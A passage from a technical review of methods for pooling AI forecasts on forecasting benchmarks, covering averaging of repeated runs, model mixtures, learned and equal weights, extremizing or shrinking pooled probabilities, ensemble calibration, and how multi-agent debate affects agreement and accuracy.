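The temperature should also be the same for past and new questions. A correction fitted to the union of thirty answers at a temperature of 0.4 would probably make the interval too wide at 1.0, where the answers are more spread out but about equally accurate.

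## Forecasting benchmarks: averaging repeated runs and different models

In forecasting benchmarks, AI systems answer yes/no questions about real events, such as whether the chat company Discord will announce plans for a stock market listing before a certain date. Each forecast is a single probability, so the main options for combining forecasts are the plain mean, the median, the log-odds mean and weighted versions of these. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that is continually updated with new questions from prediction markets, forecasting sites and public datasets.

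### Ten runs of one system

*AIA Forecaster* describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which ten agents, all based on OpenAI's o3 model, separately research the same question. Each agent chooses its own searches, so the runs can differ because they find different evidence, as well as by chance. The table gives Brier scores on 498 ForecastBench questions, before any statistical correction.

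| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run, picked at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |

Averaging helps, but the choice of average hardly matters. The three pooled scores differ by at most 0.0004, a tenth of each one's improvement over a single run.

The choice between median and mean matters more when combining people's forecasts. On the same questions, the median forecast of about 49 members of the public scored 0.145, while their mean scored 0.159. For panels of about eight superforecasters, the median scored 0.111 and the mean 0.112. The median helps most when some forecasts are far from the rest, which seems to be rare among runs of one system.

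Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few runs. As in the formula for shared and own error, the mean of $N$ runs has an expected Brier score of $S_\infty + B/N$, where $B$ is the variance among runs on the same question and $S_\infty$ is the expected score with unlimited runs. The scores for one run and ten runs imply that $B$ is about 0.0047 and $S_\infty$ about 0.1135, so five runs should score about 0.1145 and a hundred about 0.1136. On a second set of 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the measured score followed the same pattern, improving steeply from one run to five and slightly from five to fifteen.

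The floor of 0.1135 includes both shared error and error that no forecaster could avoid, because even a perfect forecaster can't know how every event will turn out. For an event with a true probability of 30%, the average squared error is at least 0.21. These figures therefore can't be compared with the shared error in the Fermi study.

Averaging repeated runs also makes comparisons between systems more reliable. With one run per question, total scores varied noticeably between repetitions, even over 1,610 questions, so a ranking based on single runs may partly reflect luck.

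### A supervisor in place of an average

The Bridgewater team also tried to improve on the mean by having another language model, a supervisor, read all ten forecasts and the reasoning behind them. They tested three versions of the supervisor on the same 498 questions.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reads the ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
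| Plain mean | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor searches for evidence to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

The first two versions did worse than the plain mean. According to *AIA Forecaster*, the models gave too much weight to outlying opinions. The third version lists the points on which the runs disagree, such as the base rate for an event, then searches for information to settle them. Its new forecast replaces the mean only if this version reports high confidence in the change.

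The supervisor's gain over the mean is only 0.0015, and the team published no significance test for it. The score for a single random run on these questions differed by slightly more, 0.0017, between two of their comparisons (0.1182 and 0.1199). A mean of ten runs varies less than a single run, so the supervisor's gain could still be real, but it needs to be replicated on other questions.

In preliminary tests on ForecastBench, Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that a similar supervisor did worse than the plain mean. Murphy gives no scores for these tests.

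An example from Murphy's system shows what a good supervisor could add. The question was whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Five runs gave an average of 57%, and the answer was no. Only one run took into account that the site used fixed map images, which take a long time to update, and it gave 28%. An average can't show that one run used the decisive fact, but a supervisor that read the reasoning might notice it.

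The searching supervisor adds evidence that none of the ten runs had, so it isn't really a pooling rule. A fair test would compare it with the mean of more than ten runs at the same total cost.

### Plain or log-odds averaging over five runs

Murphy compared the plain mean with the log-odds mean on 400 ForecastBench questions, using up to five runs of an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both improved with more runs. The log-odds mean did slightly better overall, but not consistently, so this comparison gives little reason to prefer it.

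Murphy offers two explanations for any advantage the log-odds mean has over the plain mean. It stays further from 0.5 when the runs agree, and it is less affected by failed runs, which the system records as 0.5. If four runs give 95% and the fifth fails, the plain mean drops to 86% and the log-odds mean only to 91%. Leaving failed runs out of the average would solve that problem more directly.

Krüger's result that a plain average never scores worse than its members do on average doesn't extend to the log-odds mean. Suppose two runs give forecasts of 10% and 99%, and the event doesn't happen. The runs' scores average 0.50. The plain mean of the forecasts is 54.5%, which scores 0.30. The log-odds mean is 77%, which scores 0.59, worse than the runs' average. Murphy's agent can't submit a forecast above 98% or below 2%, which limits this problem.

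The agent keeps structured notes as it works, recording a running probability and the evidence for and against. On market questions, these notes reduced the typical spread among runs from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0, but the typical error (the square root of the Brier score) fell by only about a quarter. A user who treated the spread as a measure of uncertainty would have wrongly concluded that the forecasts had become three times as reliable. Averaging runs that agree this closely can also improve the forecast only slightly, so any large further gain has to come from better evidence or from other models.

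### How often models give the same wrong answer

In an early test of mixing models, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) put 31 yes/no questions from a live forecasting tournament to twelve language models and took the median of their forecasts. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) reports that the result was statistically indistinguishable from the forecasts of a crowd of 925 people. With only 31 questions, the test could have missed a sizable gap. It also used only one pooling rule, so it can't show whether the median was a good choice.

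A mixture can gain more when its models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
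| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. On Helm, agreement was also about 5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy, and higher still when both models were accurate. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

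Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement because multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong options. Even two people who had never met would choose the same option more than a third of the time when both were wrong. Accurate models mostly miss questions that are very hard or have a mistake in the answer key, and on those they may well all choose the same option. The rise in agreement with accuracy is therefore not clear proof that good models are becoming more alike.

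The same study had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from human ratings correlated at about 0.65. If this applied to forecasts, averaging even a very large group of models would reduce error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones. But any quirk in the human ratings appears in every model's "error", which inflates the correlation.

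Two models that are both wrong on a yes/no question always agree, so neither measure applies directly to yes/no forecasts. Studies of forecasting models instead examine how far the models' probabilities differ and whether adding a model improves the pooled score.

### The hardest model to replace

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. They work at Mantic, a London company that builds AI forecasting systems. They tested how best to allocate five forecasts per question, using 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI systems.

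They chose five forecasts from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open-weight OpenAI model that Mantic had trained on forecasting questions. Allowing at most three forecasts from any one model gives 101 possible combinations. The best combination had two forecasts from Mantic's model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi.

They then excluded each member in turn and looked for the best team without it. Their score is a rescaled log score on which always forecasting 50% earns 0 points and perfect forecasts earn 100.

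| Excluded model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1.7 |
| Mantic's model | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok ranked third on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of GPT-5 and Gemini than GPT-5's and Gemini's differed from each other. Mixing only GPT-5 and Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, and adding Mantic's model gained about 2.7 points.

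The idea is sound, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same 113 questions they scored it on, and they gave no confidence intervals. They treat the ranking of the models as robust and the exact sizes of the differences as indicative. Even the ranking may depend on very few questions. The score is an average over all 113, so raising a team's probability for the true outcome from 10% to 38% on a single question would add 1.7 points. Murphy, who analyzed the same tournament, found that most of the questions were easy and that a hard subset accounted for most of the differences between systems.

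The study also can't show how much repeated runs help, because Mantic ran each model three times and averaged the runs before forming any team. Adding a second "forecast" from the same model therefore gave that average more weight without reducing its noise, so the study compared only different weightings of five models.

The five models were about equally accurate, and differences between models' errors should matter most in that case. In the Fermi study, the models differed greatly in skill, and no mixture of models significantly beat a team made up of only the best one.

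### Fifteen models without search

Douven compared simple averages with learned rules. Fifteen models, from small ones that run on a laptop to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, gave probabilities for questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The models could not search the web. The main test used 94 questions whose outcomes came after every model's training data ended, so the answers could not have been in that data.

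The two learned rules were a logistic regression, which gives each model's forecast its own positive or negative weight, and a small neural network. Douven trained both on 160 earlier questions. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

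| Rule | Brier score | Ability to rank events |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.343 | not given |
| Plain mean | 0.313 | 0.498 |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 0.657 |
| Always saying 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 0.633 |

The log-odds mean did even worse than the median. Douven takes the learned rules' gains as a sign that they exploit differences between the models' errors. But always forecasting 0.5 beats every individual model, every simple average and the neural network, so a rule could look very good here just by staying close to 0.5.

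The regression improves on the plain mean by 0.072, but ignoring the models and always forecasting 0.5 would improve on it by 0.063. Only the remaining 0.009, about an eighth of the regression's improvement, could reflect skill at combining the models.

The per-question counts fit this explanation. The regression beat the plain mean on 46 of the 94 questions. The plain mean was also on the wrong side of 0.5 on 46 questions, which are exactly the questions where a forecast of 0.5 would have beaten it. The two sets of 46 may not be the same questions, but heavy shrinking would produce this pattern.

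A formula that Douven extracted from a neural network offers another test. It uses only two models:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(p_1-p_2)}},$$

where $p_1$ is the forecast of Gemini Pro and $p_2$ that of Claude Haiku 4.5. If the two agree, the formula gives 0.5, even if both are certain that the event will happen. At the extremes, when one says 0 and the other says 1, it gives 0.27 or 0.73. It scored 0.243, almost as good as the regression with all fifteen models.

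Douven takes this as a strong sign that the benefit comes from a few models whose errors complement each other, but the formula would do well with almost any two models. If their forecasts typically differed by 0.3 and the difference carried no information, the formula would score about 0.256, far better than the plain mean. The observed 0.243 is only slightly better, and it probably overstates the formula's accuracy because the network behind the formula had trained on up to 48 of the 94 test questions.

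Shrinking leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so it can't explain why the ability to rank events rose from 0.498 to 0.633. By a common approximation, 0.633 is a little over two standard errors above 0.5, so the regression probably did extract some information that the plain mean lost. There is weaker evidence that this information came from models whose errors were less correlated with the others'. The regression tended to give those models larger weights, but with only fifteen models the rank correlation of 0.48 falls just short of significance.

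Some models had seen the outcomes of many of the training questions, so a regression could give a model more weight because it had memorized answers, which does not help on new questions. The plain mean of the smaller models had a Brier score 36% worse than that of the large commercial models on the full set of 208 questions, but only 9% worse on the clean questions.

Search seems to matter far more than any of these rules. On 64 live market questions, *AIA Forecaster* reports a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. The score without search is much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5. Douven's results are a useful warning about models that guess without evidence, but they offer little guidance on combining models that have searched for evidence.

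### Pairs of weaker models

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* tests learned weights on a much larger set of questions. It sorts 70 models with forecasts on ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that every member answered. Within each group, it sets aside the most accurate model and checks whether any two of the others can match it when combined. There are 1,121 such pairs.

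The learned linear rule is

$$p = \min(1,\; w_1p_1 + w_2p_2),$$

with weights that can't be negative but need not add up to 1. The learned log-odds rule does the same with log-odds. The study fits the two weights for each pair on half of the group's questions and scores the result on the other half.

| Rule | Pairs that match or beat the best model | Pairs within 5% of its score | Pairs that match or beat both members |
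|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Learned log-odds | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |
| Plain mean | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds mean | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |

The fitted weights suggest that this improvement comes from lowering the forecasts rather than from learning how much to trust each model. In the best pairs from groups with at least 4,000 shared questions, the two weights add up to between 0.66 and 0.79. One rule gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a weight of 0.52 and Mistral Large 0.14, so the pooled forecast is only 66% even if both models are certain of a yes. This pair still scores better than the best single model in its group (0.148 against 0.177).

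Weights like these lower every forecast, which helps if the models' probabilities are too high on average. The learned log-odds rule can't do this, because when its weights add up to less than 1, it pulls forecasts towards 0.5 and so raises the low ones. It succeeded only slightly more often than the plain mean. Most of the linear rule's advantage therefore probably comes from scaling the forecasts down, rather than from finding the right balance between two models. The study didn't include a rule with equal weights and a fitted scale, which would have separated the two effects.

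The study does recalibrate each weaker model on its own, and it concludes that this recalibration can't generally explain the gains from pooling. But it doesn't test a recalibrated plain mean. The main comparison also applies no correction to the best model, while the pairs get one as part of their weights.

The use of test data affects the results in two opposite ways. The study picks the best model in each group by its score on the test questions, so some of that model's lead will be luck, which makes it harder to match than a model chosen in advance. The paper's headline result is that at least one pair succeeds under the learned linear rule in 11 of the 16 groups, but this counts the best of many pairs after seeing the answers. The largest group has 136 pairs, and even with the plain mean, at least one pair succeeds in 8 of the 16 groups. The 28.1% figure is more relevant to a user who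 has to pick a pair beforehand, because it counts all pairs equally.

That figure may still be somewhat too high. The study splits the questions at random, so closely related ones can end up on both sides of the split. For example, one question might be whether two events will both happen, and another whether only the first will. The weights can then be fitted using partial information about the outcomes they are tested on.

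Using more than two models helped little. With two models, the learned linear rule found a successful combination in 11 groups. With three it did so in 12, and with four or five in 11. This is more convincing than the other group results because luck should produce more successes at larger team sizes, where there are more combinations to try. The largest group offers 136 pairs but 6,188 teams of five, and searching all of those teams still found no additional successes. The result agrees with the theory that correlated errors set a minimum error that adding models can't reduce.

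The learned linear rule did particularly well on finance questions. The best single models scored between 0.210 and 0.247 on these, hardly better than always forecasting 0.5, compared with 0.075 to 0.111 on politics. As in Douven's test, fitted rules helped most where the original forecasts were poor.

### Equal or learned weights

Combining two forecasters with different strengths is a cleaner test, because the fitted weights add up to 1 and can't change the scale. *AIA Forecaster* combines the Bridgewater system's forecasts with prediction market prices. The system was less accurate than the market on the 1,610 market questions, scoring 0.126 against 0.111 (lower is better), but adding its forecasts to the market's still improved accuracy. The best weights were about one third for the system and two thirds for the market, and the combination scored 0.106 on questions left out of the fit.

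The published figures also show roughly what equal weights would have achieved. If forecaster 1 gets weight $w$, the Brier score of the weighted average is

$$wS_1 + (1-w)S_2 - w(1-w)D,$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two scores and $D$ is the average squared difference between the forecasts. The fitted weight of one third implies that $D$ is about 0.045. Equal weights would then have scored about 0.107, almost the same as the fitted ones.

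On 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097 (lower is better). The fitted combination of the two scored 0.079 on questions left out of the fit, and equal weights would have scored about the same. Both scores are worse than the system's own. The system had already seen the market price, and averaging in a forecast that a system has already used can easily make the result worse.

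Learning weights also adds error, which grows with the number of models. As a rough rule, fitting $k$ weights by least squares to $n$ past questions raises the expected Brier score by about $k/n$ of its value. This increase is less than 0.001 with two weights and 500 questions. With fifteen weights and 160 questions, as in Douven's study, it would be about 0.02, more than twice the 0.009 gain that shrinking didn't explain. Douven's regression penalized large weights, which reduces the increase but doesn't remove it.

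The evidence therefore favors equal weights for a few models of similar accuracy, preferably ones whose forecasts have differed in the past. A clearly worse model should be included only if it improves the pooled score on past questions. If past outcomes are available, it is better to use them first to correct the overall scale of the average, which takes only one or two parameters. Separate weights make sense with two or three models and several hundred resolved questions that none of the models could have remembered. Anyone who fits separate weights should compare the result with an equally weighted average that has had the same correction, because the uncorrected average is too easy to beat when the forecasts are badly calibrated.

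## Forecasting benchmarks: when to extremize the pooled forecast and when to shrink it

Two groups working on AI forecasting got better scores by adjusting their pooled forecasts in opposite directions. The Bridgewater team behind *AIA Forecaster* moved its forecasts away from 0.5, while Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, pulled theirs towards a base rate.

### Two systems, opposite corrections

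On 498 ForecastBench questions, the plain mean of the Bridgewater system's ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140. The table shows the score after each correction.

| Correction | Fixed in advance | Fitted on the benchmark's other questions | Fitted on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremized log-odds mean | 0.1085 | not tested | not tested |
| Isotonic regression (any curve that never falls) | not applicable | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
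| Straight line | not applicable | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The fixed slope is √3 (about 1.73), from Neyman and Roughgarden. It would suit ten calibrated forecasts only if their errors had a correlation of about 0.53, but it did almost as well as a slope fitted to the benchmark itself. A slope fitted on another dataset kept only about half of the improvement, and isotonic regression kept almost none.

The score of 0.1076 may slightly overstate the benefit of Platt scaling. *AIA Forecaster* reports the same score for its complete system, which includes the searching supervisor, so some of the gain may come from the supervisor. The extremized log-odds mean improved the score by 0.0055, and none of that gain can come from the supervisor.

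Li and colleagues used three agents based on GPT-5.4 mini, which exchange arguments before giving their final forecasts. They averaged these forecasts and then applied

$$\hat p = 0.30 + w(\bar p - 0.30),$$

where $w$ is 0.5 if the average $\bar p$ is above 0.30 and 0.8 otherwise. High forecasts therefore move further than low ones. They tested this on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, a set they call PolyGym, and on 231 questions from another benchmark, FutureX.

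| Correction | PolyGym | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the other dataset | 0.1632 | 0.2069 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the same dataset | 0.1591 (in-sample) | 0.2033 (in-sample) |
| Shrinking towards 0.30 | 0.1575 (in-sample) | 0.2006 |

Li and colleagues chose the shrinking rule's three numbers by looking at the PolyGym questions, so its PolyGym score is in-sample. FutureX is the fair test, and there the rule improved the score by 0.021. It also scored 0.006 better than Platt scaling fitted on PolyGym, but 231 questions are too few to tell which is better.

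### One forecast under each correction

A forecast of 0.70 has log-odds of 0.85. Multiplying 0.85 by 1.73 gives 1.47, which is a probability of 0.81. Multiplying 0.85 instead by 0.56, the slope Li and colleagues fitted on PolyGym, gives 0.48, which is a probability of 0.62.

Their fitted correction also has a constant of −0.51, which lowers the forecast much further, to 0.49. The next table shows each correction applied to four forecasts.

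| Forecast | Slope 1.73 | Slope 0.56 alone | Slope 0.56 with the constant | Shrinking towards 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

A correction with a slope $a$ below 1 and a constant $b$ pulls forecasts towards the probability whose log-odds are $b/(1-a)$, rather than towards 0.5. That probability is 24% for PolyGym, where 23.2% of questions resolved yes, and 34% for FutureX (fitted slope 0.38, constant −0.41), where 35.5% did. Both fitted corrections therefore shrink forecasts towards almost exactly the base rate.

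Under the Brier score, raising a forecast from 0.70 to 0.81 helps if more than about 76% of such forecasts come true. Lowering it to 0.49 helps if fewer than about 60% do. Between those two rates, both changes make the score worse.

### Hedged or overconfident forecasts

The Bridgewater team thinks language models hedge, probably because of training on human feedback. In one of its examples, an o3 agent had to forecast whether a swimming world record would stand for another month. The agent estimated a chance above 99% from the record's 14-year history, then lowered its answer to 97% in case something unexpected happened. Changing the prompt did little to stop the hedging.

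Another of the team's examples is weaker. An agent gave a 60% chance that a corporate bond index would go up, and the index had gone up in about 61% of past months. It did go up, but one outcome can't show that 60% was too cautious.

The human results also cast doubt on training as the main cause. In hindsight, the best slope was 2.27 for the Bridgewater system and 1.72 for the median superforecaster on the same questions, even though the superforecasters had not been trained to please users as chatbots are. Their forecasts may have needed extremizing because individual superforecasters held different evidence, or because these questions turned out to be more predictable than careful forecasters expected.

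Li and colleagues found instead that their model was overconfident, mostly when it leaned towards yes. They also built their own version of the Bridgewater design, with ten agents and a supervisor, but it used GPT-5.4 mini and replaced search with a fixed set of documents. Shrinking its forecasts improved its score from 0.190 to 0.165 on PolyGym and from 0.276 to 0.222 on FutureX.

This is good evidence that the number of agents and the pooling method don't determine whether the pooled forecast needs extremizing or shrinking. But the two studies used different models, evidence and questions, so they can't show which of these differences matters most.

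The uncorrected forecasts from the version without search were also poor. A constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved yes would have scored better, at 0.178 on PolyGym and 0.229 on FutureX. As in Douven's test, shrinking helps a lot when the original forecasts are worse than a constant forecast.

### The share of questions that resolve yes

Extremizing away from 0.5 is risky when most questions resolve "no", because it raises every forecast above 0.5. On PolyGym and FutureX, those were the ones already too high.

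ForecastBench has more questions with nearly certain answers. Murphy calculated that, among its recurring question types, those about whether a swimming record will stand resolve yes 99% of the time, and those about whether armed conflict in a country will jump tenfold resolve yes about 0% of the time. Hedged forecasts on such questions should move closer to 0% or 100%. But questions about whether a stock price will rise resolve yes 58% of the time, and every system Murphy compared did about as well as chance on them, so extremizing those forecasts would mostly amplify noise.

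A low yes rate doesn't fully explain why shrinking helped Li and colleagues. They reweighted their questions to simulate other yes rates and reset the 0.30 to match. At a yes rate of 50%, shrinking still improved the PolyGym score from 0.247 to 0.236.

At 70% it improved the score from 0.309 to 0.263, which is still worse than the 0.210 from always saying 70%. Reweighting can't show how the agents would behave on a new set of questions, because their prompt warned them that events with a deadline are less likely to happen in time than discussion of them suggests.

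### How much evidence the runs share

Each Bridgewater run does its own searches, so the runs together can have more evidence than any single run, which is the classic reason to extremize. Li and colleagues' agents draw on one fixed set of at most 20 documents per question, and by the final round each agent can read any document that another has cited, so their individual forecasts miss much less of the evidence.

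Separate evidence probably explains only part of the Bridgewater result, though, because the runs agree too closely. If each run were calibrated and the best slope of 2.27 came entirely from separate evidence, the runs' errors would have a correlation of about 0.38 in the simple model of correlated clues. Forecasts on the same question from forecasters about as accurate as these runs would then typically differ from their mean by about 20 percentage points. The scores for one run and ten runs imply a spread of only about 7 points, so the individual forecasts were probably also hedged.

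Li and colleagues' slope of 0.56 implies that each agent's log-odds were too large by a factor of 1.8 if all the agents made the same errors, and by more if some of their errors cancelled.

### Corrections by question source

Murphy tested a version of Platt scaling that treats each source of questions separately. It uses one slope $a$ and one constant $b$ for all questions, plus an offset $\delta_s$ for source $s$:

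$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b + \delta_s.$$

The fit penalizes large offsets, so a source with few questions can't move far from the others. Murphy reports that the system tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic and other statistics.

The opposite biases come from two different forecasters inside one system. Murphy found that the language model handled seasonal data such as temperatures badly, so a statistical tool that looks for similar past cases makes the DBnomics forecasts on its own. A single correction for the whole system could still be wrong for both forecasters.

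The offsets are also a limited remedy. With a slope of 1, an offset of −0.4 lowers a forecast of 0.70 to 0.61, but it also lowers 0.30 to 0.22, which is more extreme. That helps if the forecasts are too high, but a source whose forecasts are too extreme in both directions needs its own slope.

Neither version of Platt scaling clearly improved the overall score of the system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, showed small gains. The gains were larger when the prompt left out the market's forecast, probably because seeing it already keeps the model's forecasts reasonable.

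Murphy also tried shrinking forecasts more when the five runs disagreed more. Tuning this rule on other questions set the shrinkage to zero, which left the ordinary log-odds mean. So a well-informed system may need neither extremizing nor shrinking.

### Correct the pool, not just its members

Ranjan and Gneiting proved that an average of different calibrated forecasts is underconfident, so the pooled forecast needs correcting even if each model was calibrated first.

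Rahaman and Thiery (2020) found this in practice when combining neural networks. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, they trained networks to sort images into 100 classes and corrected them with temperature scaling, which for two classes is Platt scaling with a slope of $1/T$ and no constant. The calibration error below is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

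| Forecast | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, uncorrected | 70.8% | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Average of uncorrected networks | 78.4% | 5.9 | 0.78 |
| Single network, calibrated | 70.8% | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Average of calibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2 | 0.86 |
| Average, then calibrated | 78.4% | 3.4 | 0.77 |

Calibrating the networks before averaging them gave a worse result than averaging them uncalibrated. The uncalibrated networks were overconfident, and averaging partly offset that. Averaging the calibrated networks made the result underconfident.

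As Wu and Gales (2021) explain in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, an averaged forecast's confidence in its top answer can't exceed the members' average confidence in theirs. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence matches their accuracy of about 71%. The averaged forecast is therefore at most about 71% confident, which is too low because it is right 78% of the time. A pool of calibrated members can have the right overall confidence only if pooling makes it no more accurate than its members are on average.

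The correction can also come before the averaging, as long as it makes the average calibrated. Rahaman and Thiery got similar results by applying the same temperature to every network, chosen to calibrate the pool. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) also uses a shared temperature before averaging, because this lets researchers inspect the corrected members. An advantage of correcting after averaging is that it never changes the pool's top answer.

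With the log-odds mean, applying a common slope before or after averaging gives the same result. But the slope that calibrates a single forecast is usually too small for the pool, because it doesn't account for the evidence that the other forecasts add. The single-forecast and pooled slopes are almost the same for repeated runs that nearly agree, so the difference matters more when combining different models.

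The choice of measure to minimize when fitting the correction also matters. Wu and Gales chose temperatures that minimized the calibration error. For one of their ensembles, correcting the average reduced that error from 2.5 to 1.8 points but worsened the log score from 0.670 to 0.685. Fitting the slope to minimize the log score or the Brier score avoids improving calibration at the expense of accuracy.

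Wang (2026) makes a similar but weaker case in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, using game theory to argue that calibrated models with correlated beliefs produce a biased average. The proof assumes that the plain average of the models' calibrated beliefs is the correct probability given all of them. Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem rules this out unless the beliefs are identical, so the paper's neural-network experiments are better evidence than the proof.

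### How many resolved questions a correction needs

Rahaman and Thiery fitted their single temperature on 50 to 500 labeled images, depending on the dataset. With 50 images in ten classes, the correction reduced the average calibration error from 13.9 to 3.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points across different choices of images. More flexible corrections overfitted such small samples.

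You can probably learn less from 50 yes/no questions than from 50 images with ten possible labels. If the forecasts are calibrated and all equal to 30% or 70%, the standard error of a fitted slope is about 0.36 with 50 independent questions, 0.18 with 200 and 0.12 with 500. So 50 questions are usually enough to tell whether the right slope is closer to 1.73 or 0.56, but not whether a slope of 1.2 is better than leaving the forecasts unchanged.

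Estimating the base rate takes fewer questions. In their reweighting test, Li and colleagues estimated it from 30 resolved questions, and the scores were within 0.002 of those with the true rate. This was enough to adapt an existing correction to a new yes rate, but they did not fit one from scratch, since they kept the two shrinking weights from PolyGym.

Related questions provide less evidence than independent ones. Murphy's 791 outcomes come from only 355 distinct questions, because many questions ask about the same quantity on several dates. Murphy tested the calibration by leaving out one outcome at a time, so the fit could still include other dates for the same question, which could make the results look too good. Leaving out all of a question's dates together would be a fairer test.

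## Debate experiments: pooling confidence after models have talked

Models' forecasts usually move closer together during a debate. Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than agreement between forecasters who worked separately, even though it can look like growing certainty.

In the earlier example, two forecasters each say 0.7 because of independent clues, so the right pooled answer is 0.84. If they explain their clues to each other before forecasting and update correctly, both say 0.84. A user who still treats the forecasts as independent would combine them into 0.97, counting each clue twice.

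If the clues conflict, one forecaster starts at 0.7 and the other at 0.3, and the correct forecast is 0.5. If the second defers to the first, both end at 0.7. The evidence was evenly split, but a reader would need to see the initial forecasts to know that.

### Convergence without better answers

Fortuna and Bertalanič let their teams revise their Fermi estimates twice after seeing teammates' answers. In teams of five copies of one model, the typical interquartile range fell by 93%, from 0.211 to 0.014 orders of magnitude. This means the middle half of a team's answers spanned a factor of about 1.6 before the debate and 1.03 after it. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five teammates ended with exactly the same number on half or more of the questions.

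The standard deviation of the shared error was 2.64 orders of magnitude (a factor of more than 400) both before and after the debate. The average of five first answers had an error of 2.251 orders of magnitude. Debate lowered this to 2.233, a 0.8% improvement that required generating three times as many answers. Debate helped eight of the models and hurt four.

A second experiment separated the effect of seeing teammates' answers from the effect of revising. When agents saw only their own previous answer, their teams' error fell by 0.029. When they saw teammates' answers, it fell by 0.021, which is not significantly different. The spread within teams rose to 0.427 when agents revised alone, but fell from 0.221 to 0.048 when they saw each other's answers. So the agents converged because they saw each other's answers, while the small gain in accuracy came from revising.

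Because of a software fault, some agents saw the wrong numbers for their teammates' answers. Excluding the affected teams did not change these results for single-model teams, but Fortuna and Bertalanič draw no conclusion about debates between different models.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran a similar test on questions with definite answers. Ten agents, all copies of one small model, answered each question and then revised twice, either alone or after reading the other nine agents' reasoning. The team's answer was the most common one, and agreement is the share of agents that gave it. The table shows final-round results for arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers and for hard multiple-choice questions.

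| Model and task | Agreement, revising alone | Agreement, debate | Team accuracy, revising alone | Team accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | 73% | 84% | 61% | 59% |
| Llama, arithmetic | 47% | 68% | 41% | 39% |
| Ministral, arithmetic | 55% | 42% | 48% | 21% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 82% | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 64% | 80% | 48% | 45% |
| Ministral, multiple choice | 84% | 84% | 65% | 62% |

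Debate never beat revising alone, although the differences for Llama are not significant. For Qwen and Llama it increased agreement without improving accuracy.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that agents adopted their teammates' most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, with the highest rate coming from Qwen on the multiple-choice questions. This figure probably overstates how often agents gave in to the majority, because the measure seems to include agents who already held that answer. When agents saw answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions instead, they "adopted" the most common one 24% to 25% of the time, which is what chance would produce with four options. Qwen's agents also agreed 87% of the time before any exchange.

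### Confidence after a debate

On the arithmetic problems, debate made Ministral's agents less accurate but no less confident. After debating, they were 98.1% confident on average, but only 14.4% of their answers were right. Agents that revised alone were also overconfident, averaging 97.9% confidence with 37.3% of their answers right. Reading the other agents' reasoning seems to have confused the debating agents. Conformity doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, since they agreed less after the debate.

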